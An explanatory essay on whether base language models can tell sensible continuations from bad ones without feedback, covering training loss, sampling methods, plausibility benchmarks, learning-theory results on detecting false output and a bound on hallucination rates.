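# Whether language models can tell good continuations from bad ones without feedback, and what training signals would supply it

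## What does a model learn when it is trained only to predict text?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each thing that could come next. Developers make one by adjusting a neural network's internal numbers (its parameters) until it predicts a very large collection of human writing (the corpus) as well as they can manage. A model with only this training is called a base model. The assistants that most people use have also gone through post-training, which is all training after the base model, including training on demonstrations, people's preferences between outputs, and the results of tests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an early case, InstructGPT. OpenAI trained its base model GPT-3 on demonstrations from hired labellers, then collected rankings of the model's outputs for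 a further round of training.

The objective of base training measures only how closely a model's predictions match what people wrote, with no term for whether a text makes sense, is true or is well written. Many critics have therefore concluded that a base model cannot tell a good continuation (the text it produces, or could produce, after a given opening) from a bad one until people or tests supply feedback. Whether that follows depends on what the model learns in the process of learning to predict text.

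### The loss, and one update

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. The list for Meta's LLaMA models has about 32,000 entries, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), a review of how developers train models on human feedback. At each position in a text, the model computes a score for every token on the list. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

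The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Multiplying thousands of small numbers is awkward, so practitioners add their logarithms instead. The sum is the text's log-likelihood, and base training adjusts the model's parameters to maximize it across the corpus. This is the same as minimizing the loss, which for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it.

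Given the opening "The cup fell and", a model might assign a probability of 0.5 to "broke", 0.3 to "shattered" and 0.01 to "sang", with the remaining 0.19 spread thinly over the rest of its vocabulary. If the next word in the training text is "broke", the loss is -ln 0.5, or about 0.69.

To see which way the update goes, write the loss in terms of the scores: it equals the logarithm of the softmax total, minus the score of "broke". The slope of this expression with respect to any wrong token's score is just that token's probability. For the right token it is the probability minus 1. A training step moves each score against its slope, so "broke" goes up in proportion to 0.5 and every other token goes down in proportion to the probability it already had. With a step size of 1, far larger than any real one, the result looks like this:

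| Token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| broke | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.66 |
| shattered | 0.30 | -0.30 | 0.18 |
| sang | 0.01 | -0.01 | 0.008 |
| all others together | 0.19 | -0.19 in total | 0.15 |

"Shattered" would have been a perfectly good word here, and the update pushes it down thirty times as hard as "sang". Before the step "shattered" was thirty times as probable as "sang"; afterwards it is about twenty-two times as probable. On this one example the model has become slightly worse at separating sense from nonsense. Nor does the rule protect sense in general: had the line come from a fairy tale in which the cup sang, the loss would have been 4.61 and the same formula would have pushed "sang" up by 0.99. (In a real network the step changes parameters that all the scores share, so the scores move less tidily than in the table, but the pressure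 on each of them is the one shown.)

### What the corpus adds

Training continues past that point, on many passages about falling cups, plates and vases, and in some of them the word to predict is "shattered". If training stopped before those passages, the critics would be right almost by definition.

Suppose that after openings like this one people write "broke" half the time, "shattered" three times in ten and "sang" once in a hundred, and that the model's probabilities match. The update raises the score for "shattered" by 0.7 in 30% of cases and lowers it by 0.3 in the other 70%. Both come to 0.21, so the score doesn't change on average. The same happens for "sang", which rises by 0.99 once in a hundred times and falls by 0.01 in the other ninety-nine. The increases and decreases balance exactly when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the writing. If "sang" turns up only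 once in ten thousand times and the model still gives it 0.01, the decreases outweigh the increases until its probability has fallen to match. Chaudhari and colleagues give the general result that maximising log-likelihood is the same as minimising the KL divergence between the distribution that produced the corpus and the model's own. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

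A model trained to predict text assigns higher probability to sensible words because people mostly write sensible things. The training text therefore gives it indirect information about what makes sense. This information also applies to sentences that were not in its training data, because the model uses the same parameters for similar words, such as "cup" and "vase".

*Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) tested how well the probabilities from three small base models reflect quality, using plausibility as the standard. Plausibility here means roughly how likely or common the described event is in the real world. The models were Mistral, Falcon and MPT, each with seven billion parameters. The test used 786 pairs of sentences from two earlier datasets, each with one plausible and one implausible sentence, and counted how often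 a model gave the plausible one more probability. Guessing would score 50%.

The base models ranked the pair correctly in 93 to 97% of cases when the implausible sentence was impossible ("The laptop bought the teacher"), and in 91 to 93% when it was only odd ("The actor won the battle", against "The actor won the award"). They scored lowest, at 71 to 82%, on pairs that swapped two people, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". The models fell short of the human raters in every case except Falcon on the impossible sentences.

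The swapped pairs are the best evidence because both sentences use the same words, so word frequency cannot explain the result. It could explain the result for "award" and "battle", since probability depends on how common a word is as well as on whether the sentence makes sense. Probability also depends on the sentence's length and how the software cuts it into tokens. The corpus itself adds a distortion that no choice of sentence pairs can remove. People tend to write down what is new or unusual and leave out what everybody knows, a tendency called reporter bias, so frequency in text is a skewed record of frequency in the world.

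The same gap between text and the world limits what calibration can mean for a base model. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right. Log-likelihood training pushes the model towards this match for the next token, as the cancelling pushes show. But if seven writers in ten repeat a mistaken belief after a certain opening, a perfectly calibrated predictor of text gives the mistake a probability of 0.7. A model may also lose its calibration as a predictor of text when the material is unfamiliar. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), warns that the model is "not necessarily well-calibrated in its predictions on novel inputs", but supports this only indirectly, with the finding that GPT-3's performance varied much more than people's across standard benchmarks.

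### Scoring human text, writing its own

A model produces text of its own through sampling. The software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the opening, feeds the lengthened text back in and draws again. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less probable tokens. At 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.7, the odds of 30 to 1 for "shattered" over "sang" grow to about 129 to 1. At 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which causes problems such as repetition.

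Base training involves none of this. The model always predicts from the real preceding text, even where it would have written something else, and the loss always concerns the real next token. At temperature 1, the model in the example would write "The cup fell and sang" about once in a hundred attempts, but no step of base training grades that sentence. The update lowers the probability of "sang" because the page had a different next word, not because a reader found the sentence absurd. Some pages in a modern corpus were written by machines, but training treats them like any other page, as text to predict.

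Once "sang" is in the text, the model uses it to predict everything that follows, so the most probable next words are those that suit a story about a singing cup. The model can go on predicting very well from a beginning it should not have written.

GPT-3 had the faults one would expect from training only to predict text. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that its samples sometimes repeated themselves, lost coherence over long passages, contradicted themselves or contained non sequiturs. The paper also identifies a weakness in the training objective, which "weights every token equally". Training therefore penalizes a one-word mistake that makes a sentence false no more than an equally improbable choice of preposition.

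### Early versions of the claim

GPT-3 also made the complaint famous. In August 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article for MIT Technology Review, that its output was grammatical and even idiomatic but not reliably accurate. They also published the trials behind the article in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, which lists 157 short openings with GPT-3's continuations. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis judged whether each continuation was reasonable, and counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 that they called flawed.

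The count means very little, as Marcus and Davis themselves acknowledged. They designed the openings to be difficult, tried them beforehand on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and threw out the ones it handled well, keeping no record of them. The list does show that a base model of 2020 could produce fluent nonsense about everyday life. It is less clear that the model had no better continuations available. In one opening, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. At temperature 0, GPT-3 wrote that the host cut the door in half with a table saw. At temperature 0.7, with some other settings changed, it wrote that the host took the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. For the opening about bleach in cranberry juice, temperature 0 gave the better continuation, in which the drinker went to hospital. Under the looser settings, the drinker took another gulp and found that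 it tasted fine. Each trial graded a single continuation, so these trials did not measure how the model would have ranked the two against each other.

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, noted that models trained only to predict text have no grounding in video or physical interaction with the world, and named learning the objective from humans as a promising next step. OpenAI's model cards for the GPT-3 family, short public statements of the models' uses and limits, also listed human feedback among the kinds of experience the models lacked. When OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, it partly blamed GPT-3's untruthful and toxic outputs on its training to predict the next word of internet text rather than to do safely what a user asked.

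All of this concerns models that developers have long since replaced, but the underlying argument has lasted better. *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021), an unfinished essay whose author no longer stood by all of it, argues that predicting how a text will continue differs from saying something sensible. The corpus includes many people who were ignorant, careless or odd, and a good predictor has to reproduce their mistakes when it continues their writing. A foolish continuation is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge to do better, since it may be an accurate guess at what a foolish writer would say.

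### Three things that "can tell" might mean

A model might tell good text from bad in any of three ways. It might assign the better of two texts a higher probability, answer correctly when asked which is better, or use that judgement while writing to avoid producing the worse one. People who argue over whether base models "know" when they are talking nonsense often mean different abilities, and a model that has one does not necessarily have the others.

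Kauf and colleagues found that a model can rank sentences by plausibility much better through its probabilities than through its answers to questions. On the swapped pairs, base Mistral gave the plausible sentence more probability 82% of the time. When the researchers showed it both sentences and asked which was more plausible, it scored 63%. On a yes-or-no question about a single sentence that spelled out the meaning of "plausible", it scored 50%, which is chance. Falcon and MPT stayed at chance on every wording the researchers tried. The version of Mistral with post-training on instructions scored 84% on the question about two sentences, but its ranking by probability was less accurate than the base model's, at 73% instead of 82%. For Mistral, at least, post-training seems to have made the judgement easier to get by asking and a little harder to get from the probabilities.

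The poor answers deserve only limited weight, because the models were small and the questions came without worked examples. To answer, a model has to interpret the question and format its reply correctly as well as judge the sentence, and a base model has not been trained to answer questions.

Using this judgement while writing requires still more. Ranking compares two finished sentences, whereas sampling commits to one token at a time, before there is a finished sentence to compare. In the discussion under the essay, nost described their own thinking as a game between a "babbler" that produces plausible talk and a "critic" that listens to all of it and can then discard it. Plain sampling has no such critic. By the time an argument is recognisably bad, its first half is already in the text, and the model goes on to predict what follows a bad argument.

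A commenter there calculated how quickly per-token errors compound. If each token has a 90% chance of being acceptable, a 100-token passage has about a three in 100,000 chance of avoiding a fatal error. At 99% per token the chance is 37%, and at 99.9% it is about 90%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that later text can't repair them, so it underestimates the success rate of a model whose prompt gives it room to correct its mistakes.

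## Is the text a model finds most probable also the best?

The text a model finds most probable is not always the best. If it were, software could write well by searching for the continuation with the highest log-likelihood. Translation systems do something close to this with beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones at each step. This works up to a point, but when engineers widen the search and find texts of even higher probability, the translations tend to get worse.

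### The likelihood trap

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how the quality of a text, meaning a reader's overall impression, changes over the whole range of probabilities. They used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue the first 20 words of articles. Every continuation was 30 tokens long, so length could not affect the comparison. They picked 100 continuations, ranging from very improbable to very probable, and 146 crowdworkers graded them on a five-step scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

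The average grade rose with log-likelihood up to about -58 and then fell. Zhang and colleagues call this the likelihood trap. One of their openings is about a company that changed its phone menu to push callers towards email, and it breaks off at "you can still get a live".

| Continuation | Log-likelihood | Average probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| "answer from a female administratoria", then strings of random letters | -229 | 0.0005 |
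| "message or call on line", then a complaint that the company is making excuses | -86 | 0.06 |
| "link to a phone number here", then the opening again, word for word | -23 | 0.46 |

The last column is the log-likelihood divided by 30 and converted back to a probability, assuming natural logarithms. Zhang and colleagues label the three texts as nonsense, reasonable and repetition. The repetition is e^63 times as probable as the reasonable text.

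The shape of the curve matters more than the exact turning point, because raters often disagreed and the turning point seems to depend on the opening. In a follow-up on paired ratings, raters' agreement was about 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one opening that the researchers plotted, 99.5% of ordinary samples were less probable than the cutoff, so sampling would almost never fall into the trap. For some other openings, nearly half the samples were more probable than the cutoff.

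Zhang and colleagues then based a sampling method on this finding. Their "selective sampling" draws whole continuations from the model, discards any beyond the turning point, and favours the more probable ones among the rest. It did worse than every method that chooses one token at a time, which suggests that total probability is a poor guide to quality even below the turning point. In a further test, raters compared continuations with the same total log-likelihood and clearly preferred those sampled at temperature 0.7 to those from plain sampling. Texts with the same total can differ in quality because thirty fairly likely words can add up to the same log-likelihood as twenty-nine very likely words and one absurd one.

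### Why the most probable text is bad

The phone-menu example suggests a cause of the repetition, though the experiment did not test causes. Human writing contains refrains, forms and page headers, so once a text has begun to repeat a sentence, the next word of that sentence is usually a very good guess, and each copied word makes the next an even better one.

The numbers fit this account. The repetitive continuation consists of seven new tokens, counting the full stop, and 23 copied from the opening. If the new tokens were as hard to predict as those of the reasonable continuation, they would account for about 20 of the 23 points of lost log-likelihood, and the copied tokens would have a probability of about 0.88 each. A search for the most probable text will find such a loop if it can, because no original text of the same length would be as probable.

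The training data may be part of the cause. Zhang and colleagues cite 2018 work on machine translation by Myle Ott and colleagues, who avoided the problem by training on a much smaller collection in which they had checked every example. Such checking is hard to do with a corpus the size of the web.

Even a perfect model of clean text would have some version of this problem, though. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) explain why in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, using a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 100 flips, the most probable sequence is all heads. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable, since 40 of its flips have probability 0.4 instead of 0.6. But about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences have 60 heads, and only one is all heads. As a result, between 50 and 70 heads will turn up about 97% of the time. All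 heads will never turn up in practice, so a person shown a hundred heads in a row would rightly doubt that they came from this coin.

Meister and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language. They define the information in a text y as minus the logarithm of the probability that a model q gives it, so that surprising texts carry more:

I(y) = -log q(y)

The average information of texts drawn from the model is its entropy:

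H(q) = -Σ q(y) log q(y)

For the hundred flips the entropy is 67.3, which is also the information in any sequence with exactly 60 heads. All heads carries only 51.1. Their expected information hypothesis holds that text which people find human-like usually has information close to the entropy of human language, for some margin ε:

H(p) - ε ≤ I(y) ≤ H(p) + ε

Here p is the true distribution of human text, which the model approximates. Text with less information than this is dull, and text with more is hard to follow.

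To test the hypothesis, Meister and colleagues further trained a version of GPT-2 larger than the basic one on stories and used another model, BART, for news summaries. They generated texts by several methods and had people grade the stories for fluency and naturalness and the summaries for quality and accuracy. For each prompt, they estimated the entropy from 100 samples and set ε to one standard deviation. Human-written texts and the best-rated machine texts clustered around the entropy, while the worst-rated ones tended to have much less information. Texts within ε of the entropy received higher grades on average than texts outside that interval.

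Fewer than 5% of the rated texts were less probable than the interval allows, because nearly all the methods favoured probable text. The study therefore gives much stronger evidence that text can be too predictable than that it can be too surprising, although the random letters in the phone-menu example make the second claim hard to doubt. The hypothesis also gives at most a necessary condition for good text. A paragraph of nonsense can have the right average surprise, just as sixty heads followed by forty tails carries exactly the expected amount of information without looking typical of coin flips.

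### Temperature and nucleus sampling

Developers deal with this problem mainly by changing how the software draws tokens. Lowering the temperature makes improbable tokens less likely but still possible. Top-k sampling draws only from a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, which Ari Holtzman and colleagues introduced in 2019, draws from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, such as 80%.

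Suppose again that after "The cup fell and" a model gives "broke" a probability of 0.5, "shattered" 0.3 and "sang" 0.01. Nucleus sampling at 80% keeps the first two, rescales them to 0.625 and 0.375, and never picks "sang". The same setting might keep dozens of words after "Her favourite animal was the", where dozens are reasonable, while top-k sampling keeps the same number after both openings.

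In the main experiment by Zhang and colleagues, raters compared nearly 10,000 continuations from such methods. Plain sampling gave the most varied text but also the worst. The token-by-token methods all did about equally well when their settings allowed a lot of variety, but when the settings allowed little, nucleus sampling did best, followed by top-k and then temperature. The researchers attribute plain sampling's poor quality to the training objective, which trains a model to give good text a high probability but does not require that all probable text be good.

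These methods improve the writing without evaluating its quality, because they use only the model's probabilities and a cutoff. They drop "sang" because its probability is low, and would drop an apt but surprising word with the same probability. They also fail to stop nonsense that has a high probability, such as copied tokens with a probability near 0.88, which pass any of these cutoffs.

Later work on such methods has not closed the large gap with human writing. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) reports earlier ratings of 300 texts on a five-point scale. Human text averaged 3.26, compared with 2.30 for contrastive search (a method designed to reduce repetition) and 2.00 for beam search. Automatic detectors could hardly tell text produced by some settings of contrastive search from human writing, so what made the text harder to detect did little to improve its quality.

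### Newer tests on whole texts

GPT-2 is an old model, and its tendency to loop may be weak evidence about larger models. Tests from 2025 and 2026 still find that high probability is a poor target, though the relation they measure between probability and quality is weaker.

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compared the quality of stories with how predictable they were to a range of models. Among continuations by human authors, less predictable text scored higher, but the effect was very small (an average rank correlation of 0.07) and was significant for only 56% of the combinations of model and dataset. In one collection of stories, quality peaked at a moderate level of surprise for 79% of the models, much as the expected information hypothesis would suggest. But the scores came from a model trained on experts' preferences,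 which may score unusual prose too highly.

When answers are either right or wrong, a very low probability is a useful sign that an answer is wrong. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) accepted answers to mathematics and common-sense questions if their log-probability was above a threshold and rejected the rest. Sorting accuracy rose quickly as the threshold increased from very low values, changed little between -2.5 and -1.0, and fell above -1.0. The paper concludes that probability is better for filtering out bad answers than for choosing the best one. The fall above -1.0 is weaker evidence than it seems that highly probable answers are worse, since a strict threshold also rejects correct answers with ordinary probabilities.

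### Length, word frequency and paraphrase

Whole texts are hard to compare by probability largely because they differ in so many ways, the simplest of which is length. Every extra token multiplies the total probability by a number no greater than 1, so short texts have an advantage. Meister and colleagues note that in machine translation, the most probable output is often no text at all. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens removes that advantage but can favor long texts instead. The first words of a text are hard to predict and later words have more context, so longer texts tend to have better averages.

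Word frequency is harder to correct for. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) scored simple sentences with five models, from BERT (2018) to the 30-billion-parameter MPT. Many of the sentences came in pairs with the roles swapped, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". The more plausible people found a sentence, the less plausible they tended to find its reversal. The models' scores for the two versions were positively correlated, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.95. A sentence's probability evidently depends far more on which words it contains than on whether the event makes sense.

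A model also has to divide its probability among different ways of saying the same thing, a problem called paraphrase competition. Suppose that after "The doctor told him to" a model gives 15% each to "rest", "lie down", "take it easy" and "stay in bed", and 25% to "run". Resting gets 60% of the probability in total, but "run" is the most probable wording. Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings of each meaning would solve this, but a long answer has too many wordings to list.

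In the same study, Kauf and colleagues found that probability depends only loosely on meaning. They scored pairs of near-synonymous sentences, such as "The author finished the novel" and "The writer completed the book". Human plausibility ratings for the two sentences correlated at 0.90, while the models' scores correlated at 0.56 at most. Changing a sentence from active to passive had much less effect, with correlations of 0.79 or more. A fair test of how well probability reflects plausibility should therefore keep the words and length as constant as possible.

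### Choosing the sensible ending

One widely used test, *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), only partly meets this condition. It contains short descriptions of everyday events, taken from video captions and how-to articles, each with its real ending and three false ones. In one, a woman with a bucket is trying to bathe a dog that keeps running away. In the real ending, she gets the dog wet and it runs off again. In a false one, she climbs into a bathtub with it.

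To make the false endings hard to spot, the researchers generated many with an early language model and trained a classifier to pick out the machine-written ones. They replaced the endings it caught easily, trained a new classifier, and repeated this until the classifiers' accuracy stopped falling. Human workers then removed false endings that seemed realistic. People chose the real ending 95.6% of the time, and the best model, BERT-Large, chose it 47.3% of the time. Random guessing would give 25%.

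Those first scores don't measure raw probability, because the models had trained on thousands of HellaSwag questions with the answers marked. Researchers now usually test models without training them on the task. They attach each ending to the description and count the one with the highest log-likelihood per token as the model's answer. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) tested models this way in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*. Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters chose correctly 62% of the time. Their results imply 84% for Qwen 2.5 and 87% for OLMo 2, each with 32 billion parameters. All three models are well behind the strongest models of 2026.

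The scores are weaker evidence that probability favours sense than they seem, because models often choose the real ending even when the description is removed. Without it, OLMo 2 still chose the real ending about 65% of the time and Qwen 2.5 about 62%. Across the models tested, roughly 68% of choices were the same with and without the description. Chizhov and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to inspect the questions, with human checks on a sample. They found wildly implausible wording in the false endings of 85% of the questions, and grammatical errors or typos in the false endings of 69%. The small Llama model also did better when the real ending was the longest, scoring 72%, compared with 59% otherwise.

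These faults are serious for a benchmark of common sense, but they are less damaging to the idea that a model's probabilities separate good text from bad. An ending that advises people to use "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" is bad text in any context, so giving it a low probability is correct. Including the description raises OLMo 2's score from 65% to 87%, and that gain is the better measure of how well probability tracks whether an ending fits.

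Attempts to repair the test have had different results. *BenchMarker* (2026) examined GoldenSwag, a cleaned version, and found that the share of questions with several correct answers had fallen from 18% to 4%, but grammatical inconsistencies had become more common. Accuracy rose from 78% to 84%. *HellaSwag-Pro* (2025) instead built a new set in Chinese, for which human annotators chose the most confusing false endings. Models from several families averaged only 58 to 68% on it, but these results can't be cleanly compared with likelihood scores because the language was different and the models were prompted directly.

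### Possible and impossible events

Pairs of sentences that differ by a single word, or only in word order, come closest to a controlled test. In the older of their two studies, Kauf and colleagues found that models separate sensible events from impossible ones more reliably than from unlikely ones. MPT gave the sensible sentence more probability in 97% of pairs when the other was impossible and in 84% when it was only unlikely. For GPT-2 the figures were 95% and 74%. People also did slightly worse on the unlikely events, at 95% against 100%. Larger models did better on the unlikely events but did not close the gap.

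In all these pairs, however, the sensible sentence describes something typical, so a model could succeed by giving familiar events higher probability, without distinguishing possible events from impossible ones. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) separated typicality from possibility by varying the last word of sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the ...". A doctor is the typical discoverer. A patient or a guest could also discover a cure, but a medication or a stamp could not. Of these four words, only "patient" and "medication" suit the topic. The study tested only base models and compared the probabilities they gave to whole sentences, using 154 English pairs for each comparison. For four of these models, the table gives the percentage of pairs in which the possible sentence received the higher probability, with chance at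 50%.

| Possible against impossible | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 14B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor, stamp | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| doctor, medication | 98 | 94 | 97 | 96 |
| patient, medication | 79 | 73 | 79 | 77 |
| guest, stamp | 79 | 75 | 77 | 80 |
| guest, medication | 31 | 17 | 39 | 39 |

The score in the last row is worse than guessing, and every model tested scored between 17 and 43% on that comparison. Fitting the topic raises a word's probability more than making the event impossible lowers it. The same thing happened in Mandarin, where no model did better than chance. Size did not help either. Among the Pythia models, which differ mainly in size, the smallest scored 30% at the end of training and one nearly a thousand times larger scored 29%, although the larger one did much better on the easier comparisons.

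The probability of a sentence combines how well its words suit the topic, how common they are and whether the event could happen. In these pairs, the first two favor the impossible sentence and the third favors the possible one. For example, a writer discussing a disease is much more likely to use the word "medication" than "guest". The results therefore don't show that the models have learned that medications discover cures. The experiment covers only one kind of impossibility, lifeless things doing what only living ones can do, and its largest model has 14 billion parameters. Asking a model directly whether a stamp can discover a cure is a different test and has its own difficulties.

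There is some evidence that models' internal activity, the numbers they compute on the way to a prediction, separates plausible from implausible sentences more cleanly than their probabilities do. Kauf and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell the two apart using this activity. For impossible events, the classifiers did as well as classifiers trained on human ratings. For unlikely events, they generally did worse. The researchers did not test them on pairs like the guest and the medication, where probability fails. The classifiers also needed training examples that included sentences labelled as implausible.

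## Can a judge of output be learned from correct examples alone?

In general, a judge of output cannot be learned from correct examples alone if it must eventually stop making mistakes altogether. This result assumes an idealised learner that never sees a falsehood marked as false. Base training resembles this case because it treats every text in the corpus as something to predict, but ordinary writing contains many falsehoods that are marked as false. The proof also sets a stricter standard than anyone expects a practical judge to meet. A separate line of theory, which starts from the base model's own probabilities, explains why the model makes errors and also implies that it learns to judge output to some extent without labels.

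### A judge that reads only true statements

Learning theorists call any set of strings a language. Here the strings are statements, and the language K is the set of all the true ones. The judge has a list of candidate languages that includes K, but it isn't told which one is K. The list must be countable, meaning the candidates can be numbered L1, L2, L3 and so on, even if there are infinitely many. At each step, an adversary gives the judge one true statement. The adversary chooses the order but must eventually include every statement in K.

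The judge inspects a language model, which the theory reduces to the set G of everything the model can output. It can check whether any particular statement belongs to G or to any of the candidates. After each example, it gives a verdict on whether G contains anything false. The judge achieves detection in the limit if, for every candidate that could be K, every order of the examples and every possible G, all its verdicts are correct from some step onwards. It need not know when it has reached that step.

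Suppose the statements are whole numbers and the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The adversary picks the multiples of 6 and gives 12 and 30 as the first examples. One obvious method is to drop each candidate that lacks one of the examples. The example 12 rules out the multiples of 5, but no example can rule out the multiples of 1, because they include every whole number. If a model outputs 20, which is not a multiple of 6, elimination alone will therefore never show that the output is wrong.

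Correct examples are enough in this case, however, because these candidates have a structure that the judge can use. It can guess that K consists of the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the examples so far. For 12 and 30 that divisor is already 6, and whatever the order of the examples, the guess is correct by the time 6 itself appears. The judge then checks the model's outputs against this guess and rejects 20, which is not a multiple of 6.

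Correct examples alone are not enough if the correct set, K, could be all the whole numbers or all but one of them. Suppose the model can output any number. It makes no errors if K contains every number, and one error if K leaves out 7. An adversary who chooses the order of examples can defeat any judge of this model by withholding 1 while showing 2, 3, 4 and so on. If the judge never reports an error, the adversary continues forever. K is then every number except 1, and the judge is always wrong. If the judge reports an error after seeing 50, for example, the adversary shows 1, withholds 51 and continues from 52 until the next report. If the reports never stop, every number eventually appears, so K contains them all and the judge has raised infinitely many false alarms.

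### Detection and identification

The two examples differ in whether a learner can work out which candidate is K. The general theorem is that a judge can detect false output from correct examples alone exactly when a learner could identify K from the same examples, meaning that the learner's guess eventually settles on the right candidate.

One direction of the proof generalises the method for multiples. The judge runs the identification procedure and treats its current guess as the truth. At step t, the judge checks the first t statements on a fixed list of all possible statements for one that the model can output but the guess excludes. The verdict stays correct once the guess has settled and the search has reached the model's first falsehood, if there is one.

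For the other direction, suppose a working judge exists. Elimination removes every candidate that lacks some true statement, leaving only K and sets that contain all of K plus some falsehoods. The learner then gives each remaining candidate to the judge as if it were a model's output. The judge eventually reports an error in each larger set and none in K, so the learner can pick the first candidate on the list that passes both tests.

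Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which collections allow identification. Every candidate needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of its statements that no smaller candidate inside it also contains. For the multiples of 6, the number 6 is enough, because any other candidate that contains 6 also contains all its multiples. In the second collection, the set of all numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of examples leaves out some number, and the candidate that lacks only that number still contains all the examples. In *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) give this collection as an example that fails the condition. They note that the regular languages, which are sets of strings that simple pattern-matching rules can describe, also fail it, though they are far simpler than human languages.

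Labelled errors change the result. If the judge receives every possible statement in some order, each correctly labelled true or false, detection works for every countable collection. The judge reports an error once it sees a statement that is labelled false and that the model can output. Any such statement appears after finitely many steps, so the judge eventually reports an error if the model can output a falsehood and never reports one otherwise.

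This contrast provides only a weak mathematical argument for human feedback. The successful judge never generalises. It keeps a list of known falsehoods, ignores the candidates, and cannot assess a statement until someone has labelled it. It succeeds only because the labels eventually cover every falsehood, which no team of labellers could achieve. The theorem gives no number of labels that would be enough for a useful judge, and it assumes that every label is correct.

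### Writing correctly without being able to judge

Producing true statements is easier than judging them. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that for any countable collection of infinite languages, a learner can eventually output only true statements it has not seen, using correct examples alone. In both number examples, the learner can output twice the largest number so far. For multiples, this is always correct. When one number is missing, the rule can fail only until an example exceeds that number, though the learner never identifies the missing number.

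The rule is reliable because it is narrow. For example, it never outputs an odd number. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that reliability often requires this kind of narrowness. If the learner must eventually be able to output every unseen true statement and nothing false, the collection it learns from must allow identification. The requirement is weaker if the learner may miss a finite number of truths. If every number but one is true, for instance, it could offer every number above the largest example. But the set of numbers it can output would then change whenever a larger example arrived. If that set must eventually stop changing, the collection must again allow identification.

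People want answers to the questions they ask, so an assistant can't always fall back on statements known to be safe. This narrow kind of reliability is therefore of limited practical use, though it shows that good writing doesn't require a good judge.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) drops the requirement that the learner eventually stop making mistakes. The learner can keep making them forever, as long as they stay below a chosen share of its outputs. This doesn't change which countable collections are possible, since Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method already handles all of them with finitely many errors, but it matters for larger collections. For any error rate above zero, there is a collection on which a learner can achieve that rate but no lower one. There is also a collection on which an adversary can prevent any given learner from ever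 producing a correct string.

These results concern the writer's error rate. A judge's task could be relaxed in a similar way, so that it only has to notice when false statements exceed some share of a model's output. When the detection theorem appeared in 2025, it was an open question whether correct examples would be enough for that. Panigrahi and colleagues also list work from 2026 on other kinds of evidence, including *Language Identification in the Limit with Computational Trace* and *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*.

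### The Is-It-Valid bound

The probability a base model assigns to each text could serve as a judge of that text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) relate the quality of this judge to the model's error rate. They are mainly interested in hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods, so they consider only a finite set of plausible strings. Each string belongs to either V, the set of valid strings, or E, the set of errors, and |V| and |E| are the sizes of these sets. Kalai and colleagues assume the training data contains no errors.

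The Is-It-Valid problem is a quiz about these strings. Half the questions show a valid string, chosen as often as it occurs in the distribution behind the corpus, p. The other half show an error picked uniformly at random from E. The base model's own distribution, written p̂, serves as the judge: it passes a string as valid if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. The share of wrong answers is err_iiv, and err is the probability that a text sampled from the model is an error. For any base model:

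err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The remaining symbol, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all strings above the threshold and the total the corpus distribution gives to them.

Suppose the model's probabilities misclassify 10% of the quiz, there are 200 errors for each valid string, and δ is 0.01. Then err is at least 2 × 0.10 − 0.005 − 0.01 = 0.185, so at least 18.5% of the texts the model generates are errors.

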